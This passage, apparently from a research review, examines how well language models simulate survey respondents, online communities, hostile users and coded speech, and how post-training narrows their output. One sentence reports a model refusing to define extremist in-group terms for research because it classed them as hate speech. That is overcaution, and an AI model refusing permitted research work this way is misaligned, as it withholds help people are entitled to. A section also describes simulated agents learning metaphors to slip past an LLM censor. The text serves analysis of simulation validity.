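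Ziaei measured this loss using 10,000 persona-question pairs from 12 countries in the World Values Survey. The study divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real respondents' answers, so a score of 1 means the two vary equally. Ten post-trained models with no special training on surveys scored between 0.58 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

The personas also added little accuracy. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6 per cent of the time, and only GPT-4o beat that, with 52.8 per cent. Ziaei then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, on survey answers. It became the most accurate model in the study, at 57.9 per cent, but its spread fell to 0.50. It kept 87 per cent of the human spread for Britain but only 11 per cent for Nigeria.

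Respondents rated how far a man is justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10. The survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o's answers did not vary either. The real Kenyan average was 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. A charity that used the simulation to plan a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya would conclude that nobody there thinks wife-beating is justified.

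Ziaei took only the model's most likely answer for each persona, so a score below 1 isn't always a failing. Even an ideal guesser's answers would vary less than real people's, because people who share a description still disagree. Ziaei estimates that such a guesser would score about 0.31 on average. The model scored lower than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it was ignoring differences that the personas revealed. Sampling at temperature 1 changed fewer than 4 per cent of its answers. The test used only six questions, all in English, so the figures for single countries are rough.

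### Exaggerated differences between groups

Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, tested whether models could continue a text in the style of its author's social class. They collected 3,677 Reddit posts and the captions of 1,094 YouTube videos, then gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text and asked for the rest. They compared the continuations with the originals on 94 features of style, such as word length and pronoun use.

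One prompt asked only for a completion. Another also told the model to keep the same style and tone, which made little difference. A third stated that the author was of lower or upper socioeconomic status.

On Reddit, the upper-status authors used longer words than the lower-status ones. Without a class label, the models used words of similar length for both groups. With the label, all four models exaggerated the difference, using shorter words than the real authors when imitating the lower-status group and longer words when imitating the upper-status group. The label also exaggerated differences in the use of verbs, pronouns and adverbs. Sometimes it shifted a model's writing in the wrong direction. For example, lower-status authors used more words that appeared only once in a text, but Mistral and Qwen used fewer when they imitated them.

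The real differences were often small. By a standard readability formula, the lower-status posts required 7.04 years of schooling to read and the upper-status posts 7.18. A model that learned mainly from descriptions of rich and poor people could easily exaggerate such a gap. Bassignana and colleagues describe the results as often "approximation or caricature".

Giving one model, Gemma, up to 80 words of each author's post instead of 20 did not solve the problem, and its style changed little. With 80 words, it came closer to the upper-status authors than to the lower-status ones.

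Bassignana and colleagues inferred class from subject matter, taking lower-status texts from searches about poverty, benefits and frugality, and upper-status texts from searches about hobbies such as golf and sailing. Some of the differences in style may come from the topic, since people describing their own debts will probably say "I" more often whatever their income. This weakens the study as a description of social class. It matters less for the finding that the models overshot, because each model continued the same posts it was compared with.

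Identity labels can produce caricature in other settings too. In one task, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to comment on a friend's social media post as a person of a given identity. It used openings such as "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man.

### How much a community's name helps

An online community gives a model more information than a demographic label does, because its members share interests and habits of speech. In *Handle with Care*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested whether models could reproduce how 207 Reddit communities (subreddits) reacted to news about Covid-19 in 2020. They collected 9,947 popular comments on 2,166 news articles. GPT-5 labelled the tone of each comment, such as "sarcastic" or "frustrated", and the researchers grouped the tones into three attitudes: positive, negative, and neutral or mixed.

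Two Gemini models wrote one comment for each post under three conditions. The prompt contained the article alone, the article and the subreddit's name, or both plus the subreddit's description of itself and an instruction to reason about the subreddit's values.

| | Article only | With name | With name, description and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 62% | 60% |
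| Attitude correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 63% | 62% |
| Tone matched a real comment, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 35% | 31% |
| Tone matched a real comment, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 31% |
| Sarcastic comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 30% | 22% |
| Sarcastic comments, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 28% | 23% |

Choosing tones at random would have given the correct attitude 40 per cent of the time. Using the tone of the most popular real comment gave it 68 per cent of the time, so the models had limited room to improve. The name helped only the newer model, and the description with reasoning helped neither model further.

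The context did make the simulated comments more accurate in aggregate. About 22 per cent of the real comments were sarcastic, and with full context both models produced almost exactly that share. They also ranked the communities more accurately by how positive they were, but they often put sarcastic comments under the wrong stories. A researcher could use such a simulation to describe a subreddit's general mood, but not to predict how its members would react to a particular piece of news.

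The models also got averages wrong. When a community had received a story neutrally or favourably, the simulated comments were too negative under every prompt. The instruction to write a Reddit-style comment may have contributed by evoking a stereotype of Reddit users as cynical. That would fit the excess sarcasm when the models were given no information about the community.

The effect of context differed between communities. When given full context instead of the article alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the tone better in 71 subreddits and worse in 103, while Gemini 3.1 Pro improved in 88 and got worse in 88. These counts probably exaggerate the real differences, because each subreddit had only about ten posts and a single chance match could move its score by ten percentage points. Wen and colleagues did not identify which kinds of community were matched less well with full context. Their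 selection favoured active subreddits, so results for the smallest communities could be worse.

### When aggregate estimates are accurate

The best evidence for simulation comes from experiments on the general public. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026) covers 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, which measured 469 effects on 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as members of such samples and predicted each effect by comparing its answers under different conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling published results. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments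 Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85.

This is compatible with the failures above, because an experiment measures the difference between two averages. If simulated people are half a point too favourable both with and without a message, the error cancels out. A correlation also ignores scale, so it would be just as high if every predicted effect were twice its true size. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Accuracy was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though similar to that of pooled experts.

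Language models' predictions become less reliable when the question is about differences between people. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. There is an interaction, for example, when a health campaign works differently for a minority than for the majority. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome of field experiments about 78 per cent of the time, but did worse on studies of gender and of places outside the West.

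The defence of simulation is therefore strongest for average effects on the American public. Asking a model for an estimate can also work better than simulating individuals. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's direct estimates of survey results were more accurate than the pooled answers of its personas. Wang and colleagues accept simulation as a supplement to human participants, for example in pilot studies. A pilot can reveal a confusing question even if the simulated respondents are caricatures.

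### Which errors come from preference tuning

Comparisons of base and tuned models show that much of the missing variation is lost in post-training, though mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Ziaei followed Llama 3.1 70B through the stages that turned it into Tülu 3. The table shows the spread of the model's answers relative to the spread of human answers. The Western group is Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, and the other group is seven countries in Africa, Asia and South America.

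| Stage | Accuracy | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The base model's answers varied too much, and equally so for both groups of countries. SFT removed half of the overall spread and opened a gap between the groups. Preference tuning restored a little of the spread. Qwen 3.5 9B showed almost no such gap, so post-training does not inevitably produce one.

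Preference tuning on other data can reduce variation. When Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B on survey answers, DPO lowered its spread from 0.73 to 0.62, while SFT on the same survey lowered it only to 0.68.

The pretraining loss is lowest when a model gives each answer as often as people do, and Ziaei's base model gave more varied answers than people. Both points count against Wang and colleagues' argument that this loss causes flattening by rewarding the most likely answer. One model in their study was trained on example answers with the moralising ones removed, and it also gave less varied answers than people. This fits Ziaei's finding that training a model to imitate example answers can flatten its output before any preference tuning.

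In *SimBench* (2025), base models reproduced human answers more accurately on questions that divided people, while tuned models were more accurate on questions where most people agreed. A model that concentrates on one answer does well when nearly everyone gives that answer. Tuned models are weakest on the questions that divide people, which are also the questions where marginal views matter most.

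The base models' advantage as imitators of social media users did not grow with size in the *Computational Turing Test*, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than smaller models. Emotional tone was the most persistent sign that a text came from a model. Human readers are easier to fool than classifiers. The paper cites *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people judged whole Reddit conversations, as evidence that models can deceive casual observers. A simulation may therefore look realistic to the researcher and still misrepresent the people it imitates.

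In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of preference tuning by using answers that people had both written and voted on. They first trained two models by SFT to imitate all the answers equally, then applied DPO to pairs from the same pool. In all four combinations of model and dataset, DPO moved the models' answers away from the human ones. No model-written text was involved, so the shift came from the difference between what people vote for and what they write.

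By contrast, when DPO started from ordinary tuned models, their answers moved closer to the human ones in three of the four combinations. These models did not yet write like the people in the data, and their answers moved closer because the preference pairs also showed them how people write. Developers whose preference pairs are written by models cannot count on this benefit.

Preference tuning can therefore make a model's typical answer less human, and it sometimes reduces variation. The outsider's view of a group more likely comes from the pretraining data. The cause of exaggerated class differences is unknown, because Bassignana and colleagues tested only tuned models. The same is true of the excessive negativity in the simulated subreddits. Repeating both tests on a base model and each of its tuned versions would show whether tuning creates these stereotypes or only preserves those already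 in the base model.

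## Simulating hostile and coded speech

Researchers also use language models to simulate people who abuse others online or disguise what they mean, usually to test how a platform should moderate them. Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, say simulation is useful because platforms restrict access to these people's data and toxic posts are too rare to collect easily. But hostile and coded speech are hard to simulate because post-training discourages hostility and a code only works if outsiders don't understand it. A model must know what a group's coded words mean to use them correctly, and researchers can test that knowledge separately.

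### Understanding in-group words

The largest test of this kind is *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums, the misogynistic Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. They used a statistical method to pick out 3,050 words from each forum that might be specific to its community. Sociologists who study these groups then accepted a word as in-group language if seeing it in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the group. They accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront. This standard is broader than coded language because it includes words that signal membership without hiding anything.

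Seven tuned models from late 2023 and 2024 then sorted the same words. Their score, called F1, combines precision (the share of flagged words that the experts had accepted) with recall (the share of accepted words that the model flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Llama 3.3 70B scored highest on both forums, with 80.0 per cent on Incels and 64.4 per cent on Stormfront. These scores are not directly comparable, because nearly half of the Incels candidates were genuine, compared with only 13 per cent of the Stormfront ones. Flagging every word would score about 63 per cent on Incels and 23 per cent on Stormfront, so Llama beat that baseline by a wider margin on Stormfront.

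Incel vocabulary is also easier to spot because its users build new words from a few parts, such as the ending "-cel". Seven such parts appear in 570 of the accepted words. Without those words, the best score on Incels fell to 71.0 per cent.

De Kock and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 define in-group words, and experts marked the definitions. When the prompt contained only the word and a general explanation of in-group language, 44.7 per cent of the definitions of incel terms were correct. With full instructions and ten posts that used the word, 90.3 per cent were correct. For Stormfront terms, the figure with ten posts was only 73.5 per cent. De Kock and colleagues suggest that Stormfront's language relies more on acronyms and symbols, which are hard to work out from context. The example posts can also mislead the model. "Apache" is a transphobic meme on one of the forums, but all ten posts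 in the prompt were about helicopters.

The rise from 44.7 to 90.3 per cent probably reflects reading comprehension more than hidden knowledge, so the lower figure is a better guide to what the model had already learned. In a few cases, mostly when the prompt did not mention research, the model refused to define a word because it classed the word as hate speech.

Some errors were serious. When Llama 3.3 translated an incel post into plain English, it took a slang term for suicide to mean forming romantic relationships. A moderator who relied on the translation would miss a possible sign of danger.

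Further training on the forums' posts also helped. De Kock and colleagues trained a small classification model on about 18 million of the posts, then trained it to rate how radical a text was. Its score on English texts rose from 56.4 to 60.0 per cent, even though most of the test texts expressed jihadist or far-right views and half of the extra posts came from Incels. The result suggests the model had seen too little extremist writing, which would fit the common practice of filtering toxic text out of pretraining data. None of these tests compared a base model with its tuned version, so they can't show whether preference tuning weakened the models' understanding.

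### Dog whistles and disguised words

A dog whistle sounds ordinary to most people but has a second meaning for a particular group, which makes it harder to spot than an invented word. De Kock and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 300 dog whistles and asked a language model for their hidden meanings. The model did better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle is. But Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether the model could recognise dog whistles in use on only five real examples, too few to estimate how often it would miss one. In *Can't Say Cant?*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5-generation models on criminal and political jargon and found that recognition varied with the subject, the type of question and the clues in the prompt.

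Newer models still miss much disguised language. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2026 on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two people had marked every expression whose meaning the writer had disguised, such as a respelled word or an emoji standing for a banned term. About 45 per cent of the posts contained at least one. Each model did the task twice, first with four examples and then with the same examples plus the researchers' list of 11 ways to disguise a meaning.

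| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts judged correctly, examples only | 79% | 82% | 80% |
| Disguised expressions found, examples only | 48% | 62% | 53% |
| Posts judged correctly, with the list | 84% | 83% | 83% |
| Disguised expressions found, with the list | 62% | 66% | 59% |

Answering "no" every time would be correct for 55 per cent of the posts. Given the list and a prompt to look for disguised expressions, the models still missed more than a third of them. GPT-5.4 judged fewer posts correctly with two of the four older, incomplete lists than with no list.

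Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied a less sinister example, Chinese restaurant reviews on Google Maps that looked positive or neutral but hid complaints. The title refers to a pun in which the Chinese for "not tasty" (*bu hao chi*), said quickly, sounds like *bao chi*, literally "newspaper eat". The best of five models, DeepSeek-V3.2, detected coded reviews with an F1 of 78 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92 per cent of the coded reviews, but a third of the reviews it flagged were not coded.

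False alarms matter more in practice than in such tests, because coded posts are rare. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese restaurant reviews and found that only 19, or 0.35 per cent, were coded. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of coded reviews and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the others. Among 10,000 such reviews, it would catch 28 of the 35 coded ones but also flag about 300 ordinary ones.

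### How much hostility simulated users produce

Simulated users need to be hostile about as often as real people are, but tuned models rarely are without careful instructions. Fidone and colleagues simulated 30 social media users with demographic profiles based on an American survey and personalities based on real Reddit users. They used an "uncensored" version of the model SOLAR-10B because ordinary chatbots avoid abusive language. They tried three prompts and counted a post as toxic if Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, scored it above 0.6 out of 1. The last column shows the KL divergence between the distribution of toxicity scores in the simulated posts and that in real Reddit comments.

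| What the prompt said about toxic language | Toxic posts and comments | Distance from real comments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03% | 1.37 |
| The user may use it | 27.43% | 0.57 |
| Decide from the user's personality and the context | 8.12% | 0.07 |

When the prompt did not mention toxicity, even the uncensored model wrote almost nothing toxic. Simply permitting toxicity in the prompt raised the toxic share about 900-fold, well above a realistic level. The model had therefore learned to write abuse but rarely did so by default, and the amount it wrote was poorly calibrated until the prompt linked hostility to the user and the situation.

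Fidone and colleagues chose the 8.12 per cent prompt partly because it closely fitted the real comments, so the fit is not independent evidence of realism. A simulation can also match the overall amount of toxicity but be wrong about which users are hostile. Toxicity had a correlation of −0.18 with agreeableness, a personality trait that includes warmth and cooperation, among the real Reddit users and −0.32 among the simulated users. The simulation exaggerated the link between personality and toxicity, much as identity labels lead models to exaggerate differences between social groups.

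Hostility can also appear in the wrong place. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, simulated a technology forum on Voat, a Reddit-like site with many far-right users. They ran the simulation 30 times with another uncensored model, Dolphin Mistral 24B, and compared the results with 30 real months of the forum. Of the simulated topics, 99.6 per cent had a close match on the real forum. The average toxicity score was slightly higher than on the real forum, at 0.143 against 0.119.

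That modest difference hides two larger errors in opposite directions. Simulated opening posts had an average toxicity of 0.116, nearly four times the real figure of 0.031, while simulated comments were milder than real ones. On the real forum, people mostly shared technology news politely in opening posts and became hostile in the replies. A moderation tool that checked only opening posts would therefore flag far more posts in the simulation than on the real forum.

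The simulation also spread activity too evenly. The most active 1 per cent of users wrote about 5 per cent of the opening posts in a typical simulated month, compared with 30 per cent in a typical real one. If the heaviest posters on a forum are also the most abusive, banning a few of them would reduce abuse much more in reality than in such a simulation. The language model may not be the only cause of these errors, because the simulated users also had no memory of their own and a fixed limit on how much they could do at a time.

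An uncensored model therefore doesn't automatically write like the members of a hostile forum. Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026) built an undercover forum agent. Their paper, *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, cites earlier work for the similar view that general-purpose tuned models sound stylistically out of place in such forums.

### Exaggeration when models see real posts

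One possible remedy is to show the model what the person has written. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, tried this with 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 American presidential election on X. Six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families replied to posts that these people had answered. In one condition, the prompt gave only the person's political leaning, and in the other it gave their username, profile text and 30 of their posts.

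Including users' real posts in the prompt made the models' vocabulary more realistic but the political positions they expressed more extreme. When DeepSeek simulated Republican users from their political leaning alone, about 45 per cent of its replies supported the Republican side. With the posts included, 95 per cent did. The simulation was least accurate for people whose own posts were mostly neutral. DeepSeek's replies for them were neutral 71 per cent of the time without the posts and 13 per cent of the time with them, so a few partisan remarks among a person's 30 posts may have been enough to make the simulated replies partisan.

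The models also overused markers of political identity, such as emoji and hashtags. About 13 per cent of the real replies contained an emoji and 4 per cent a hashtag, but both appeared in more than 49 per cent of Mistral's. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones, and some campaign hashtags were 10 to 15 times as common.

Toxicity followed a similar pattern, though less uniformly. About 5 per cent of the real replies were toxic by the same 0.6 threshold that Fidone and colleagues used. Every model produced a smaller share of toxic replies than this when the prompt contained no real posts. Adding real posts raised toxicity, but only Google's models clearly exceeded the human level.

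Nudo and colleagues also ranked each simulated reply by toxicity against the person's 30 posts in its prompt. Faithful imitations would rank near the middle on average, but most models' replies averaged above it, and many replies from Google's models were at least as toxic as the most toxic of the 30 posts. This is compatible with the 5 per cent figure, because a reply can be somewhat harsher than a person's typical post and still fall well below the toxicity threshold.

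Nudo and colleagues think models overuse slogans and other striking words because training gives extra weight to words that predict the text around them. But the pretraining loss rewards a model for using a hashtag only as often as people do. Preference tuning and the prompt are other possible causes. The prompt presented the posts as evidence of the user's personality and told the model to write "according to your profile". Nudo and colleagues did not compare base models with tuned ones or test different wordings of the prompt, so the cause remains unknown.

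*Computational Turing Test* found that the same technique made simulated replies more realistic. It covered social media in general, whereas Nudo and colleagues studied only political exchanges, where partisan signals are the easiest thing to copy.

### Code words invented under censorship

People who face moderation often change their vocabulary, and some researchers have tried to predict these changes by having models invent codes. *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulated users who tried to pass information to each other while another model, acting as a censor, read every message. When the censor caught them, they reviewed what had gone wrong and changed their approach. The scenarios were a number-guessing game, an illegal pet sale and a debate about releasing treated nuclear wastewater into the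 sea.

The simulated users became better at getting past the censor, mostly by replacing direct statements with metaphors and descriptions. They did not invent a language that people couldn't follow. In the wastewater debate, GPT-4 took longer to develop metaphors than it had on the other subjects, and GPT-3.5 only avoided the obvious words. Cai and colleagues conclude that models invent coded language more readily for simple, universal subjects than for specialised ones. This is a serious limitation for simulating real subcultures, which often have specialised subjects.

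Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed with a larger version in *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*. They treated each strategy as a short piece of text that could survive, combine with another or change at random, as in biological evolution. Pairs of simulated users went through 50 rounds of conversation, and the researchers repeated each experiment 15 times. A round succeeded only if the users reached the end without interruption. Successful rounds were then scored on how much each user had understood. Over time, the conversations grew longer and the information became more accurate.

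The researchers then asked 40 people to rate a sample of GPT-4o's successful conversations. Most of the average ratings for clarity, realism and plausibility were at least 3.4 out of 5. But the raters found some of the language forced. In one pet sale, the buyer asked for a "tropical chatterbird" instead of a parrot.

The ratings are weak evidence that the invented strategies closely resemble real ones, though Cai and colleagues take them as confirmation. The raters were members of the public, not moderators or members of a group that uses code. They saw only conversations that had fooled the censor, and they had no real coded messages for comparison. A rating of 3.4 means people found the conversations fairly believable, a much lower standard than matching how people disguise their words.

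Wan and colleagues' reviews allow a rough comparison with real coded speech, since the raters also read the conversations in Chinese. Homophones, words that sound like the intended ones, make up about 65 per cent of the coding methods in the reviews, and other phonetic spellings another 21 per cent. The rest are mostly emoji, visual tricks with characters and apparent nonsense. None of the seven categories covers metaphor or description, the methods the simulated users preferred.

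The mismatch is probably smaller than this suggests. Wan and colleagues found most of their coded reviews by searching for known phrases, which would miss a newly invented metaphor. A restaurant review also has a different purpose from a private negotiation. Firoozfar and colleagues' list of 11 methods in English does include metaphor and indirect description, alongside respelling, sound-alikes, abbreviations and nicknames. Still, the simulated users seem to have relied on only a few of the methods people use.

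The design of the simulations may explain much of this. The censor was a language model that judged what a message meant, so respelling a forbidden word would do little to evade it. Real users often face cruder filters or machine translation, which a pun can defeat. Two copies of one model also share the same associations, so each can interpret the other's metaphors. Human groups build codes from shared experiences, old jokes and repeated use, and many of their words show who belongs to the group. The simulations rewarded only secrecy and accurate communication, so the agents had no reason to invent words that signal membership.

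Models may also be poor at wordplay that depends on sound. Wan and colleagues cite benchmarks in which language models struggled with Chinese homophones and often relied on memorised patterns. Cai and colleagues instead attribute the unnatural language to RLHF, which they say gives commercial models a standard, safe style. This is plausible, given how much preference tuning narrows style in fiction. But they did not test a base model, which might have failed at the task for other reasons.

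A better test would take real and invented coded language from the same platform and period, sort both by coding method, and calculate the total variation distance between the two sets of proportions. Members of the community could also try to pick out the invented messages. Even a perfect match in methods would not prove that the words were realistic, since two groups can both use homophones without sharing any words.

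### False reassurance from simulated tests

A moderation tool that performs well on simulated code can fail on the real thing. Let *c* be the share of real coded posts that resemble the simulation, *s* the share of simulated code that the detector catches, and *u* the share it catches of real code unlike the simulation. If the detector does as well on the real posts that resemble the simulation as it does on the simulation itself, the share of all real coded posts that it catches is

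c × s + (1 − c) × u

As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of simulated code, the simulation covers 40 per cent of real usage, and the detector catches 20 per cent of the rest. It then catches 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.50, or half of real coded posts. A platform that relied on the simulated result would expect to miss only 5 per cent of them.

| Real usage that the simulation covers | Real coded posts caught (illustrative) |
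|---|---|
| 20% | 35% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 95% |

Improving the detector on the simulation would hardly help. If it caught 99 per cent of the simulated code instead of 95, the share of real coded posts it catches would rise only from 50 to about 52 per cent. If it instead caught 40 per cent of the code that the simulation leaves out, that share would rise to 62 per cent. The simulation also covers less of the real code as a community changes its vocabulary. If coverage fell from 40 to 20 per cent in a year, the detector would catch only 35 per cent of real coded posts, while still catching 95 per cent in the old simulation.

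Exaggerated hostility can mislead in the same way. Partisans would be easier for a detector to identify in Nudo and colleagues' simulations than on X, because the simulated partisans used many more slogans and hashtags.

Simulations can also be too pessimistic. The users in Cai and colleagues' experiments adapted specifically to a censor that understood meaning, so some of their metaphors may be harder to detect than most real code. If a detector misses simulated code, the failure is still worth investigating because people could start using the same methods. Success is much weaker evidence, because the test covers only the methods the model happened to invent.

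The same caution applies when researchers simulate how people respond to moderation. Fidone and colleagues compared each unmoderated simulation with versions in which users who had written something toxic received a warning. The most effective warnings came from a simulated moderator that tailored them to the user and could choose its own tone. They reduced total toxicity by 8 to 11 per cent in four of five runs and made no difference in the other. Results were less consistent for a standard warning and for tailored warnings that had to be kind or stern, and toxicity rose slightly in at least one run with each of these three kinds. But post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a simulated user might obey a warning that would only annoy a real one. Fidone and colleagues did not compare the simulated reactions with those of real people, and list this as future work.

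A platform can check a detector against real posts, and it does not need many of them. If the detector catches 100 out of a random sample of 200 real coded posts, its true detection rate probably lies between 43 and 57 per cent, which is precise enough to show that a claimed rate of 95 per cent is wrong. A random sample is hard to find, however. Researchers often start from known code words, as Wan and colleagues did, and so collect mainly the kinds of code that someone has already deciphered. Firoozfar and colleagues reduced this problem by adding posts chosen without regard to topic and having two people read every post in context. Even so, a careful reader from outside a community will overlook a dog whistle that sounds like ordinary speech, and if nobody marks a post as coded, the test does not count it as a miss when the detector overlooks it too.

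## Ways to restore range, and reasons to leave it narrow

Developers and users can try to restore lost range by changing the sampling settings, the prompt or the training. Changing the settings or the prompt takes little effort, but it helps only if the model can still write well in the missing voice and doesn't do so by default. It doesn't help if the voice has degraded or the model never learned it. There are also reasons to leave a model's output narrow, especially when the missing voice belongs to a minority whose speech outsiders could misuse.

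### Why a higher temperature brings errors first

Raising the temperature changes the probabilities at every token, including the many places in a sentence where only one word makes sense. Suppose a tuned model gives the most likely next word a probability of 98 per cent and a good alternative just under 2 per cent. The remainder is spread over 50,000 senseless tokens, each with a probability of one in a billion. At a temperature of 1, the model picks a senseless token once in 20,000 times. At 1.4, the good alternative becomes about three times as likely, at 5.7 per cent, while the senseless tokens together become about 350 times as likely, at 1.7 per cent.

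If every position in a 200-token answer looked like this, about 1 per cent of answers would contain a senseless token at t = 1, and about 97 per cent would at t = 1.4. A senseless token also damages the text after it, because the model continues from whatever the program draws.

Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. At a temperature of 1, it often named the doctor Amelia. At 1.4, one story had a Dr. Amari instead, but another kept Amelia and broke down into non-words and fragments of code.

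Top-p sampling prevents many of these errors, but it removes rare dialect words just as readily. Adjusting temperature can therefore help a little with a hidden voice, but not with a degraded or unlearned one.

### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

A prompt can increase variety without changing how the model chooses each word. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues ask a model to give five possible answers and estimate the probability of each. They can also request only unusual answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10. Lowering this limit increases variety further.

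Their explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response. The typical response to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but the typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes contains several. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for American states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12). When asked directly for a state, models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

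On poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, measured by their average distance in meaning. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked directly for stories from the opening "Without a goodbye" wrote three in which a woman called Elara has left a man called Liam. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing at his turntables. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The basic prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. A version that made the model reason first avoided the loss.

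Zhang and colleagues also report that Verbalized Sampling recovers 66.8 per cent of a base model's diversity. This figure comes from poems by one model, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Its base model scored 45.4 per cent on their diversity measure. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO, while with Verbalized Sampling it stayed at around 30 per cent throughout.

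Some of the gain may come from asking for a list, since a model writing its fifth poem can avoid repeating the first four. To compare three kinds of request, Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
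| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list accounted for nearly all of the improvement in jokes. It hardly helped with stories, so asking for probabilities as well seems to matter there.

Verbalized Sampling also made simulated people more realistic in one test. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being urged to donate to a charity, and compared the donations with those in 200 real conversations. The method brought the spread of donations closer to the real one, but the simulated donors still used more complex language than real people.

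### Teaching materials

Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared Verbalized Sampling with a human standard of 1,477 mathematics problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments that 61 experienced teachers had written on pupils' essays. Six models wrote problems for the same units and comments on the same essays, using direct requests, Verbalized Sampling and a prompt for 20 answers that "represent diverse instructional values". The researchers discarded unusable outputs before measuring variety.

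The table shows how much more alike the models' outputs were than the human ones. Tan and colleagues attribute the 66 and 27 per cent in the last column to their two frontier models, but their detailed results show that these are averages over all six models. The figures in the rows for the two frontier models come from applying the same calculation to those detailed results.

| Excess similarity over human texts | Direct requests | Diversity prompts |
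|---|---|---|
| Wording, all six models | 78% | 66% |
| Wording, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74% | 27% |
| Meaning, all six models | 51% | 27% |
| Meaning, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 18% |

The prompts therefore worked much better on the two frontier models than the headline figures indicate, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding about larger models. Among the smallest models, Llama 3.1 8B repeated more wording with Verbalized Sampling than without it on both tasks, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in its essay comments.

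Diversity prompts changed the kinds of task less than they changed the similarity scores. Problems that only require a calculation made up 49 per cent of the human set, 81 per cent of the models' problems with direct requests and 64 per cent with diversity prompts. Problems in which pupils analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations stayed very rare. Much of the new variety was in vocabulary and numbers, so a teacher who used such prompts would get worksheets that looked new but had mostly the same kinds of exercise.

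These prompts can recover hidden range, but only if the model includes the missing option in its list. A user who already knows which voice is missing can name it or supply examples, which is usually more direct.

### Rewarding spread during preference tuning

Developers can also change the objective that causes the collapse. The ordinary KL penalty does two jobs at once, since it keeps the model's answers spread out and keeps them close to the starting model. Slocum and colleagues separate the two in *Soft Preference Learning*, which maximises

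(average reward) + τ × H(π) − β × H(π, π₀)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model, which is high when it spreads its probability over many answers. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that were unlikely under the starting model. Setting τ equal to β gives back ordinary RLHF. The solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/τ) × exp(r(y)/τ)

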